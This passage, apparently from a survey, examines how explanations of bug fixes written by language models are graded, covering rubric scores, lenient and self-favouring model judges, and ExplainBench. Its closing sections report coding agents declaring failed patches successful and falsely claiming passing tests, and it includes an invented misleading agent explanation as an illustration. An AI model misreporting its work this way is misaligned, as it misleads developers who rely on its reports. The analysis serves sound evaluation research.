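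FuseFL's explanations also show that ratings for clarity and informativeness reveal little about correctness. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.9 for clarity and 5.7 for informativeness, nearly the same as the human explanations, which averaged 5.9 and 5.8. But only 22 of FuseFL's 30 explanations counted as correct, meaning that at least nine of the ten raters agreed they were. The other eight weren't necessarily all wrong, but at least two raters had doubts about each one.

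Models can do the rating too. In *RCEGen*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rated each explanation for correctness (C), clarity (L) and depth of reasoning (D), meaning how well it connects the symptom to the cause. The ratings went from 1 to 5, and the overall score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was their plain average:

```
Q = (C + L + D) / 3
```

The paper describes correctness as the most important of the three, but this formula gives it no more weight than clarity. A fluent explanation can therefore make up for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a judge rates answer B, the false claim that gcd's base case tests the wrong variable, and a correct explanation that is clumsy and brief. These ratings are invented:

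| Explanation | C | L | D | Average of all three | Average without clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B, wrong but fluent | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Correct but clumsy | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The wrong explanation scores higher under the original formula, even though the judge marked it as wrong. In a milder case, DeepSeek-Coder's explanations were among the less correct, but the judges still gave them 0.78 to 0.84 for clarity.

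*RCEGen* eventually dropped clarity from the formula, though for a different reason. It measured agreement between the two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.71 for correctness and 0.53 to 0.65 for depth, but only about 0.12 to 0.22 for clarity with most of the models. The two best models kept their places under the new formula.

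The judges' agreement on correctness is limited evidence that their ratings were accurate, because they received only the bug report and the explanation, without the code or the developers' fix. They could check whether a cause was consistent with the report, but often not whether it was the actual cause, so they may agree on an explanation that is plausible but wrong. The paper lists its reliance on model judges as a significant limitation. *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* compared model judges with people on explanations of code and of software requirements, and found that the two don't always agree.

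Rating the parts of an explanation separately can keep good style from hiding a wrong diagnosis. *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (2026) separates the position of the bug, its cause and the change. For each part, the rater answers yes or no to whether the explanation is correct, complete and needlessly complex. An explanation that gives the right line but the wrong cause therefore gets a "no" for the correctness of the cause.

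### What raters need in order to judge correctness

A separate question about the cause only helps if the rater can answer it. The studies differ a good deal in the materials they gave raters. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provided the most complete set, and its annotators had to use these materials to understand the bug before judging the explanation.

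| Study | Raters | Material besides the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *RCEGen* | two models | bug report |
| Widyasari and colleagues | ten programmers | faulty program with the faulty line highlighted |
| Xu and colleagues | ten novices | task, faulty program, correct program, failing tests |
| Nguyen Tung and colleagues | two annotators, and a third for difficult cases | faulty program, developers' patch, model's patch, bug report, failing tests |

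Raters can use the faulty code and the failing test to check whether the explanation fits the failure. The bug report or task description describes what the program should do, and the developers' patch shows what had to change. Without that patch, raters have to find the bug themselves and may accept the first plausible cause they read.

Even the full set may not be enough for answer D. It names the right line and its patch is identical to the correct one, so a rater who only compares the patches will probably accept it. The rater also needs to run the program or see the values from the failing run. The faulty function turns gcd(35, 21) into gcd(14, 21), and the repaired function returns 7 for both. This call therefore preserves the correct result, and answer D's claim that it computes the wrong value is false.

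## Grading with a rubric and a model as judge

A rubric replaces one overall rating with several questions, each with its own pass condition. Porbeck and colleagues, whose definition of a failure explanation appeared earlier, built a rubric of six yes-or-no criteria. Language models judge four of them, and simple counting rules decide the other two. This makes it practical to grade and compare thousands of explanations, so the researchers could test which evidence a model needs and whether better explanations lead to more repairs. Both results depend on whether the model judges can recognize a bad explanation.

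### Twelve defects and 93 combinations of evidence

Porbeck and colleagues translated 12 Java defects from Defects4J into Python. They chose defects that they could reproduce reliably and that affected only a small part of the code. For each one they prepared eight pieces of evidence:

- the code
- the failing test
- the error message
- the docstring, a short description of what a function should do
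- four program slices, which are selections of related lines

A backward slice contains the lines that can influence a chosen point in the program, and a forward slice contains the lines that this point can influence. The other two types are a block slice and a union of slices. For gcd, the docstring might be "Return the greatest common divisor of a and b", which describes the goal but doesn't help explain why the calls never end.

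Three inexpensive models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote the explanations. They worked from 93 combinations of evidence: each of the eight pieces alone (8), every pair (28), every set of three (56) and all eight together (1). Each model explained each defect three times per combination, so its average for one combination covers 36 explanations but only 12 different defects.

### The six criteria

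Each criterion is worth one point:

- Readability (C1): the text has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12 or lower.
- Problem identification (C2): the explanation identifies the actual problem.
- Explanation clarity (C3): it gives a clear causal chain from the fault to the failure.
- Actionability (C4): it helps the developer take the next step.
- Contextual adequacy (C5): it contains at least two explicit references to the code, such as line numbers or function names.
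- Brevity (C6): it is suitably short.

The total score of an explanation e is the plain sum, from 0 to 6:

```
q(e) = C1 + C2 + C3 + C4 + C5 + C6
```

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is an old formula for estimating how many years of schooling a reader needs:

```
grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59
```

The three invented answers about gcd show what the criteria catch. Answer A gives general advice about recursion, B wrongly blames the base case, and C correctly explains that `b` never changes. A strict judge might score them like this:

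| Criterion | A, generic | B, false | C, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Problem identification | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation clarity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Actionability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contextual adequacy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brevity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total q(e) | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The rubric ranks the answers in the right order, but some of the points could easily change. All three answers pass the readability check, so it doesn't help to separate them. By a hand count, A and B are at about grades 6 and 5. C, the correct answer, is the least readable by this formula, near grade 10, mainly because expressions such as `gcd(14, 21)` have many syllables when read aloud. A longer correct answer with more code could fail the check.

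B loses the point for contextual adequacy only because it has no line number or function name. If it began "In line 2 of gcd", it would earn the point, even though its claim would still be false. A judge might also give B the point for clarity, since its reasoning is easy to follow. B would then have five points out of six. A correct answer that said only "`b` never gets smaller, so swap the two arguments in the last line" would also have five, because it too has no line number or function name. Adding up the points, like averaging ratings, gives a true diagnosis no more weight than short sentences.

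### Which evidence raised the scores

For DeepSeek, the code and the failing test were the most useful evidence. Pairs that included the code scored 1.18 points higher than pairs without it, and pairs that included the test scored 0.97 points higher than those without it. In sets of three, the gains were 0.99 points for the code and 0.80 for the test. Code and tests also helped Grok, and the union of slices added about 0.47 points to its pairs. GPT-5 mini benefited mainly from slices.

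When a slice was the only evidence, most of the increase in scores came from contextual adequacy. This may be a weak improvement, because a model given a list of relevant lines can mention two of them without identifying how they caused the failure.

Sets with a docstring tended to score lower. For DeepSeek, they scored 0.44 to 0.61 points lower than sets of the same size without one. Porbeck and colleagues suggest that docstrings can add noise. But in a set of fixed size, a docstring also takes the place of another piece. Suppose a docstring contributes nothing and the other seven pieces contribute half a point each on average. A pair with a docstring would then score half a point lower than a pair without one, which is about the measured difference, even though the docstring did no harm.

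Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed documentation without replacing it and got a different result. In *BRIEF*, they had GPT-6 Luna turn documentation, failing tests and code into a diagnosis for a repair agent, which correctly repaired 256 of 835 Java bugs. Without the documentation, which included comments in the code, the agent repaired 113. Removing the other inputs did more damage, with 91 bugs repaired without the surrounding code and 82 without the failing tests. Su and colleagues counted repairs and didn't score explanations, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But their result makes it risky to drop docstrings from a prompt on the basis of the lower scores.

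Porbeck and colleagues also warn that overly large contexts tend to make explanations vague. Their averages give this little support. With all eight pieces of evidence, DeepSeek scored 4.53 and Grok scored 4.08, both higher than with any single piece. Both models also did better with three pieces than with two. But eight pieces of evidence about a small, localized defect are not a large context compared with a repository, and the experiment did not test combinations of four to seven pieces, which could show where vagueness begins.

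GPT-5 mini is the exception, scoring 1.36 points with all the evidence and 1.64 with the error message alone. These low scores are puzzling because, in a separate check of the judges, GPT-5 mini gave its own all-evidence explanations of eight defects an average of about 3.5 points on the four judged criteria. Even if the other four defects had scored zero, the average over all 12 would be at least 2.3. Porbeck and colleagues mention that the services running the models enforced the required output format differently, which may have lowered GPT-5 mini's scores in the main experiment. Its drop from 1.64 to 1.36 is therefore poor evidence that more context made its explanations vague.

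### How well the judges matched people

Porbeck and colleagues checked the model judges in a study with 12 participants, most of them graduate students in computer science. Each participant read 24 explanations, three for each of eight defects, all written by GPT-5 mini when given the full set of evidence. Each defect came with a short description of its true root cause, so participants could check the diagnosis. They marked every explanation pass or fail on the same four criteria that the model judges use.

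The three models then judged each explanation 12 times, once for every participant's verdict. This gives 288 pairs of verdicts for each model on each criterion. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model and the participant agree. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the models can reliably replace people in judging problem identification, clarity and actionability, but not brevity.

The accuracies look good until one compares them with a judge that always answers "pass". Such a judge agrees with a participant whenever the participant passes an explanation, so its accuracy equals the human pass share:

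| Criterion | Average accuracy of the three judges | Accuracy of always "pass" | Best possible accuracy with fixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 0.862 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Explanation clarity | 0.743 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| Actionability | 0.875 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Brevity | 0.579 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

On each of the four criteria, the judges did worse on average than a baseline that always answers "pass." Only two of the 12 individual results matched or beat the baseline. Grok tied it on actionability because it passed every explanation, and GPT-5 mini beat it on brevity by one verdict out of 288.

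The last column shows why this doesn't prove that the judges are bad. It gives the accuracy of an ideal judge that sides with the majority of participants on each explanation. Porbeck and colleagues report this figure as a measure of how much the participants agreed. For the first three criteria it equals the pass share, which is possible only if, for each of the 24 explanations, at least half the participants gave a pass. An ideal judge would therefore have passed all 24 on these criteria, and the actual judges lost accuracy when they occasionally answered "fail".

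The study contains no explanation that most participants considered wrong in its diagnosis, unclear or useless, so it can't show whether the model judges would notice one. High accuracy on this sample means that the models usually accept explanations that people also accept.

Brevity is the only criterion on which a majority of participants failed any explanations, and the model judges were clearly too lenient on it. Participants passed 58% of the explanations for brevity, while the judges passed about 90%. The published rates imply that participants gave 120 "fail" verdicts. GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 of them, DeepSeek with 16 and Grok with none.

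The judges' consistency is equally weak evidence. Grok was fully consistent on actionability, but only because it passed every explanation all 12 times. GPT-5 mini's 12 verdicts on problem identification were unanimous for only nine of the 24 explanations, compared with ten for the 12 human participants. Repeating a call to such a judge can easily change the verdict.

### What a more balanced sample would show

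A better check would include many explanations that are known to be wrong. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that counts good and bad items equally, however many of each the sample contains:

```
balanced accuracy = (share of good items passed + share of bad items failed) / 2
```

A judge that always answers "pass" scores 50% on this measure, the same as a coin toss. The measure still needs enough bad items to estimate the share that the judge correctly fails. If the majority's verdict were the standard, the 24 explanations in the user study would include no bad items for three of the four criteria.

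*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives realistic error rates for model judges. In the study, 14 models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took an estimated 200 hours for five of them. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

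The next table applies these rates to two imaginary samples of 100 explanations. The first has about the same share of passes as the user study had for problem identification.

| Judge | Accuracy with 91 good and 9 bad | Accuracy with 50 good and 50 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| Passes 96% of good, fails 25% of bad | 89.6% | 60.5% |
| Passes 83.8% of good, fails 53.5% of bad | 81.1% | 68.7% |

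Balancing the sample reverses the ranking of the judges. The judge that catches the most bad explanations appears to be the worst on the unbalanced sample but is the best on the balanced one, although it still misses almost half of the bad explanations.

Porbeck and colleagues could have included some of the weaker explanations they already had, which the models wrote from the docstring alone or from a single slice, instead of using only those written with all the evidence. Sampling explanations with different scores would also have tested the judges on the range of quality they had to grade in the main experiment.

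Leniency matters even when the aim is only to compare two assistants. Collot and colleagues show that a judge shrinks the true difference by a fixed factor:

```
measured difference = (share of good passed − share of bad passed) × true difference
```

If a judge passes 96% of good explanations and 75% of bad ones, the measured difference between two assistants is 0.21 times the true difference (0.96 − 0.75). An assistant that is right ten percentage points more often than another would score only about two points higher. This calculation assumes that the judge's pass rates for good and bad explanations are the same for both assistants. If they are, the true effect of adding code or tests may be larger than the rubric scores suggest.

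### Stricter judges and better instructions

Combining several lenient judges helps only to a limited extent. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of all 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9%, with 95.5% of valid feedback still accepted. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes.

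Newer models can do much better on some yes-or-no criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared the judgments of 18 models with human labels on 2,458 criteria. On records of coding agents at work, GPT-5.4 had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, close to the human reference of 90.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 81.3%, and the older Llama 3.1 8B reached 61.7%. But a judge can check many of these criteria by reading the record, such as whether an agent followed a project's rules. To decide whether a diagnosis is true, the judge may have to work out the cause of the bug on its own.

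Judging should be easier when the judge is told what the fault is, and a rubric written for that particular bug can supply this information. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes such rubrics for patches. A model drafted them, and developers never had to start from scratch, but in nine drafts they corrected errors such as a wrong root cause or an invented explanation. Without those corrections, the judge would have measured patches against a false diagnosis.

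The wording of the prompt also affects how strict a judge is. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge assessed answers to questions about videos, with a few example verdicts in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of the answers in one sample, 29.5 percentage points more than people did. An equal majority of rejections had almost no effect. A rubric prompt with three good explanations as its only examples might therefore make a lenient judge even more lenient.

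Many judges are lenient, but not all. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer. Most judges accepted nearly everything, and two thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks judged successful. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2, was stricter and rejected more real successes. Models that judge code also tend to reject correct code too often, as the earlier results on false rejection show. A team can't assume that a judge will have the same bias on explanations as on another task.

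In two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a model grading mathematics identified the student's key mistake but still gave too many points. For bug explanations, it may help to give no further points unless the explanation identifies the problem, so that B couldn't earn a respectable total for its concrete edit and short sentences.

### When a model judges its own explanation

In Porbeck and colleagues' main experiment, the same model wrote an explanation, judged it and then attempted the repair. A model that misreads the code when writing an explanation may misread it again when judging that explanation.

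Models can also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) turned each hidden test of a programming problem into a yes-or-no criterion. The judge predicted whether a program would pass, and running the test gave the true answer. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, but among tests that a program failed, it wrongly predicted a pass about 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some models showed no preference for their own code.

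The user study shows no obvious sign of self-preference. GPT-5 mini wrote all 24 explanations, and it passed fewer of them than the other two judges did on every criterion. But it may be the strictest of the three, which could hide a preference for its own explanations. To separate strictness from self-preference, each model would have to judge explanations written by all three.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer barely reduces self-preference in judgments of medical answers. A judge from another model family is a better safeguard. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to write hypotheses about root causes in the software of autonomous heavy vehicles. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra then rate the hypotheses with the same rubric as human experts, and the study reports the models' ratings separately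 from the experts'.

### Do better explanations lead to more repairs?

Porbeck and colleagues also tested whether the rubric scores have any practical value. They asked each model to repair the defects, either from the defect's context alone or with an explanation added. The model returned a new version of the faulty function, which a program swapped in for the old one. A repair counted as a success if the test that had failed now passed. The researchers didn't run the other tests, so a successful repair could have broken something else.

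They then sorted the attempts by the explanation's total score and compared the lowest quarter with the highest. These are the success rates for explanations written from three pieces of evidence:

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.306 | 0.352 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.891 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.417 | 0.376 | 0.710 |

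The quarters differ widely, and pairs of evidence gave a similar pattern. With a single piece of evidence, the gap was only 11 to 14 percentage points. Problem identification, clarity and actionability predicted repairs better than readability, brevity and references to the code. The scores are therefore somewhat informative, even though the judges were lenient.

The attempts in DeepSeek's lowest and highest quarters may concern different defects, so its row doesn't show that a bad explanation lowers the success rate from 50% to 34% or that a good one raises it to 89%. A simple defect is easier to explain and to repair, so an attempt to fix one can end up in the highest quarter and succeed without any help from the explanation.

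Here is an invented case in which explanations have no effect at all:

| Defects | Explanation score | Repaired without explanation | Repaired with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy ones | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Six hard ones | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| All twelve | 3.5 | 50% | 50% |

Sorting these attempts by score gives a success rate of 80% with good explanations, 20% with bad ones and 50% with none. Good explanations appear to help and bad ones appear to do harm, although the model repairs exactly the same defects in each case.

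The real data are consistent with this reading. With explanations from pairs of evidence, DeepSeek succeeded in 36% of attempts in the lowest quarter and 79% in the highest, but its overall rate was 50.0%, the same as without an explanation. There is better evidence of a benefit for GPT-5 mini, whose overall rate rose from 31% without an explanation to 47% with pairs and 51% with sets of three.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because each rate without an explanation comes from only 36 attempts, three for each of the 12 defects. The reported significance tests treat the hundreds of attempts in each quarter as independent, although they concern the same few defects. Porbeck and colleagues were more careful when they asked whether high-scoring explanations led to the same minimal fix as the reference, because they resampled whole defects to estimate the uncertainty. DeepSeek's share of minimal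 fixes rose from 24% in the lowest quarter to 43% in the highest, but the interval for the difference included zero. GPT-5 mini's share fell from 38% to 19%, and that difference was also uncertain.

Using one model for all three steps adds another possible cause. The model can write a good explanation, recognize it as good and produce the right repair when it understands the defect, and may fail at all three when it doesn't. The explanation could also help just by containing the fix. Answer C ends with the corrected line of gcd, and a model can copy that line without using the sentence about `b`.

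A fairer test would compare good and bad explanations of the same defect. Porbeck and colleagues have the data for this, since each model explained every defect many times. A stronger test would randomly give the repairing model a correct explanation, a false one or none, with any proposed fix removed from the explanations. If repairs then succeeded more often with correct explanations, the difficulty of the defect couldn't be the reason.

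### The same bugs with and without a diagnosis

Su and colleagues came closer to such a test with BRIEF, a system that writes a "repair plan" describing the intended behaviour, how the code violates it, what the failing tests expect, and where and in which direction the code should change. They ran the repair agents RepairAgent and ReinFix on all 835 bugs with and without these plans. They counted a repair as correct if it matched the developers' patch or passed a manual comparison with it, a stricter standard than passing one test.

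| Agent and model | Correct repairs without BRIEF | Correct repairs with BRIEF |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66 | 204 |
| RepairAgent, GPT-6 Luna | 59 | 256 |
| ReinFix, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 192 | 309 |
| ReinFix, GPT-6 Luna | 203 | 327 |

Each row compares results on the same bugs, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gain. One of the bugs is in a Java library that reads command-line options. According to a comment in the code, the program should check whether the user has already selected another option from the same group, but the check is missing. RepairAgent had the code, the test and the error, but it used up its budget without producing a correct patch. It fixed the bug when it was given the plan, which connected the comment to the missing check.

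Some of the gain comes from the additional evidence that BRIEF collects. When Su and colleagues tested this separately for RepairAgent with GPT-6 Luna, the evidence alone raised correct repairs from 59 to 127. Turning the same evidence into a plan raised the number to 216, and having the model check and revise the plan raised it to 256. The increase from 127 to 216 is good evidence that a written diagnosis can help an agent. However, the plan also says where and how to change the code, and the experiment doesn't show how much the explanation of the bug's cause would help without those instructions.

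Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the models may have been trained on these public Java bugs. On 41 bugs that appeared after DeepSeek-V3.2's release, the gains were smaller. RepairAgent went from five correct repairs to eight, and ReinFix from 13 to 16.

BRIEF's check is itself a rubric with a model as judge. The same model that wrote the plan receives it in a separate call, without its earlier reasoning, and compares it with the evidence on four points:

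- whether the evidence supports its claims
- whether the place it wants to change fits the code
- whether it covers all the failures
- whether it is concrete enough to act on

In one case, the judge found that a plan referred to an expression that didn't exist in the source and left out one of two failing tests. The model corrected both. If a plan still fails after three rounds, BRIEF discards it and the agent works without a plan.

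DeepSeek accepted plans for 29.5% of the bugs, and GPT-6 Luna for 97.4%. The bugs whose plans DeepSeek accepted don't seem to have been mainly easy ones, because without a plan RepairAgent correctly repaired 8.5% of them and 7.6% of the others. With the plans DeepSeek accepted, it repaired 65% of those bugs. Only 31% of the plans GPT-6 Luna accepted led to a correct repair. The agent may have failed to carry out some correct plans, so the repair rate doesn't measure how many false diagnoses the judge accepted.

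## Testing whether a reader can answer questions from the explanation

A model that grades explanations against a rubric has to judge whether each one is good, and lenient models pass many bad ones. *ExplainBench* (Pan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model read an explanation and then answer multiple-choice questions about the bug and the patch. The correct answers come from running the code, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is good. An explanation scores well if a reader can learn from it what the program should do and what the patch actually did.

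The benchmark covers the explanations that coding agents write for their own patches. These patches can be hundreds of lines long, and Pan and colleagues argue that developers who can't review all of that code turn to the explanation instead.

Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the questions in detail. The model that answers them, here called the reader, sees only the explanation and the material in the question, such as the code of a test. Each question includes the option "not enough information". The explanation was too vague for that question if the reader chooses this option, and probably misleading if the reader picks a wrong answer. A yes-or-no criterion in a rubric would record both as a fail.

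### How the code supplies the answers

The answers to questions about the whole program come from property-based tests. These check a rule on many generated inputs, whereas an ordinary test checks one example, such as gcd(35, 21) = 7. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) gives the example of a function that computes reciprocals. A generator produces random numbers, a precondition filters out 0, and the test checks that each remaining number times its reciprocal is 1, apart from a tiny rounding error. Pan and colleagues made sure that each of their tests fails on the faulty program and passes on the developers' fixed version.

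For questions about one piece of code, the answers come from execution traces, which record the values of variables at each step of a run. The researchers compared the traces of the faulty and fixed programs to find where they diverge, and reviewed the differences by hand. For gcd(35, 21), the traces diverge at the second call.

Kang and Roychoudhury, who also worked on ExplainBench, had already used property-based tests as explanations in their own right. AutoCodeSherpa turns a bug report into three conditions that a computer can check. One example is a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. If f squares a number and g doubles it, the numerical value of f(g(2)) is 16, but SymPy returned f(g(2)) unchanged. The three conditions are:

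- The input condition describes the inputs that trigger the bug. Here, f is applied to g(x), for whole numbers x in a certain range.
- The infection condition describes the wrong state inside the program. At the faulty line, the argument of a function is itself a function.
- The output condition describes the symptom, which is an expression where there should be a number.

They roughly match the three conditions that Abou Assi and colleagues list for a failure. In program logic, the link between the input condition I and the output condition O is written {I} P {O}, meaning that whenever an input satisfies I and the program P finishes, the result satisfies O. AutoCodeSherpa checks this by running the faulty program on many inputs that satisfy I.

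Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury found that 85.7% of the input conditions, 79.7% of the infection conditions and 79.0% of the output conditions were accurate. A program can also run the test on a patch and reject it if the symptom remains. AutoCodeSherpa rejected more than twice as many incorrect patches this way as the best competing method. But developers usually get explanations in prose, which can't be run. ExplainBench leaves the explanation as prose and runs code only to find the right answers to the questions.

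### Four questions about the address bug

The four types of questions are about either the intended behaviour or the actual effect of the patch, and about either the whole program or one piece of code. The address bug from the Robin study is a convenient example because the crash and the fault are in different functions. `ToJson` starts reading at the end of the stream and returns an empty string, and `FromJson` then throws a `SerializationException`.

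Suppose an agent makes a change like the one Copilot Chat suggested, so that `FromJson` checks for an empty string and throws an `ArgumentException` with a clearer message. The conversion still fails. The agent nevertheless writes this invented explanation:

> Answer E. `FromJson` failed because it received invalid text. I added a check that handles empty strings, so the program can now convert any address to JSON and back. All tests pass.

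A property-based test for this bug might look like this in outline:

```
for each generated address a:
    text = a.ToJson()
    b = Address.FromJson(text)
    assert b equals a
```

One of the generated addresses contains only the city Oslo. Its JSON text, `{"City":"Oslo"}`, has 15 characters, so the stream's position is 15 after writing. Here are four invented questions about this address, one of each type. Each also has "Not enough information" as an option.

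1. Intended behaviour of the whole program: the reader sees the test without its last line. What should that line check?
   - (a) `b` equals `a`
   - (b) `b` is an empty address
   - (c) `text` is empty
2. Actual effect on the whole program: the reader sees the full test. How does it end before and after the patch?
   - (a) `SerializationException` before, pass after
   - (b) `SerializationException` before, `ArgumentException` after
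   - (c) `SerializationException` both times
3. Intended behaviour of one piece of code: what should the stream's position be when `ToJson` starts reading?
   - (a) 0
   - (b) 1
   - (c) 15
4. Actual effect on one piece of code: how does the patch change the position at that point?
   - (a) it becomes 0
   - (b) it becomes 1
   - (c) the patch has no effect on it

Now suppose the agent had made the same useless patch but described it honestly:

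> Answer F. `ToJson` starts reading at the end of the stream, so it returns an empty string. It should go back to the start first, and then `FromJson` would restore the original address. My patch only makes `FromJson` throw an `ArgumentException` for an empty string, so it doesn't fix this.

A reader who relies only on the explanation would answer as follows:

| Question | Correct | From answer E | From answer F |
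|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended, whole program | a | a | a |
| 2. Effect, whole program | b | a (misled) | b |
| 3. Intended, one piece of code | a | not enough information | a |
| 4. Effect, one piece of code | c | not enough information | c |

Answer F gets all four points even though the patch is no better. An agent can therefore solve fewer issues than another and still score higher on its explanations.

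Questions like these can also expose the error in answer D, which claims that the faulty call in gcd computes the wrong value. A reader who believes this would expect the original function to return a wrong number when tested, but it raises a RecursionError.

A false reason can go unnoticed if it leads to the right predictions. Suppose an agent repairs `ToJson` properly but writes that the position must go back to 0 because the serializer otherwise encodes the text incorrectly. The serializer actually encodes the text correctly both before and after the repair. The reader could still correctly answer every question about the position and the test result, because those questions don't cover why the position matters.

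### Results for five agents

Pan and colleagues used 297 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and took explanations from published runs of five agents: OpenHands, trae-agent, Lingxi, refact and mini-SWE-agent. They chose GPT-5 mini as the reader because a stronger model might work out more of the answers without the explanation.

To check GPT-5 mini as the reader, two researchers answered 40 randomly chosen questions, and a third settled disagreements. The Cohen's kappa between the model's answers and theirs was 0.7, or about 32 matching answers out of 40 if chance would produce agreement on 30% of the questions. Unlike the accuracy figures for the rubric judges, kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a reader that always gave the same answer would score 0. With only 40 questions, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

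Sina gives these results for three of the agents, where the explanation score is the share of questions that the reader answered correctly:

| Agent | Issues solved | Rank | Explanation score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trae-agent | 82% | 1 | 0.558 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 73% | 4 | 0.597 | 1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 59% | 5 | 0.435 | 5 |

Lingxi and refact came second and third in both rankings. The first and fourth explanation scores differ by only 0.039, or about one question in 26, so the top four agents could easily change places on another set of bugs. Still, trae-agent solved nine percentage points more of the issues than OpenHands, and that lead clearly didn't carry over to its explanations.

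The agents also differ in whether they were asked for a good explanation. According to ITBear's *AI代码助手“说一套做一套”？* (2026), another Chinese report on the study, OpenHands has to submit a structured explanation when it finishes a task. trae-agent's finish command has no field for one, and its explanations are often incomplete or too simple. The instructions for refact list what an explanation should contain, and refact also did fairly well. mini-SWE-agent's instructions don't mention explanations at all, according to Sina. The five agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the instructions caused the differences in their explanations, but asking for the root cause, the scope of the change and the expected effect takes almost no effort.

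Almost all the agents did much worse on questions about one piece of code than on questions about the whole program. OpenHands scored 0.723 on the intended behaviour of the whole program and 0.353 on that of one piece. ITBear reports averages of 0.62 and 0.38 for all five agents, so OpenHands was slightly below average on questions about one piece, although it led overall.

The agents may not have understood the details. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that agents selected the right files but few of the relevant lines. But a short explanation can be useful without giving the value of a particular variable at a particular step. "`ToJson` has to return to the start of the stream" happens to answer question 3, but a sensible summary won't cover every value in a trace. Some of the lost points are therefore for details a developer may not have wanted.

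### Vague and misleading explanations

For questions about the intended behaviour of the whole program, trae-agent's explanations led to a correct answer about 63% of the time and a wrong answer about 5% of the time, and they were too vague to answer the other 32%. According to Sina, this is the usual pattern for these questions, with agents often failing to explain the goal of the repair clearly but rarely stating a wrong one.

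On questions about the intended behaviour of one piece of code, ITBear's average of 0.38 means that the reader missed 62% of them, but this figure combines vague and misleading explanations. Wrong answers should be more of a problem in questions about the effect of a patch, because Pan and colleagues found that agents often declare a patch correct when it isn't. The explanation then gives the wrong effect, so the reader has no reason to choose "not enough information".

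The distinction also matters to developers, because a developer who reads a vague explanation can see that something is missing and ask another question or open the code. Answer E is vague about the cause of the bug, but it is also misleading about the effect of its patch, and nothing in the answer would alert the developer to that. A single score would hide that the second problem is more serious.

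### Declaring a failed patch a success

In one case from the benchmark, Lingxi changed a method that the bug-reproducing test never ran, so the patch couldn't affect the failure. Lingxi still described the issue as fully resolved and its solution as robust and backward-compatible. For such cases, ExplainBench's questions about one piece of code include the option that the patch has no effect.

In Sina's retelling, Lingxi also reported that all 59 related tests had passed. This may well be true, since a patch normally can't make a test fail if the test never runs the patched code. But if those tests had also passed before the patch, their results are no evidence that Lingxi fixed anything. Better evidence would be a test that failed before the patch and passes after it.

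Agents falsely claimed that the tests passed for most of their failed patches. ITBear reports a rate of 79.3% overall and 83% for Lingxi and mini-SWE-agent, but later in the article it gives an overall figure of 73%, apparently for the same thing, so the exact rate is uncertain.

If an agent makes this claim almost regardless of the result, a developer learns little from it. Take mini-SWE-agent, which solved 59% of the issues, and suppose it claims success for every working patch and for 83% of the failed ones. Of 100 patches, 59 work, and about 34 of the 41 failed ones come with the same claim:

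```
share of claimed successes that work = 59 / (59 + 34) = 63%
```

Before reading the explanation, the developer could give the patch a 59% chance of working. The claim of success raises this to only 63%.

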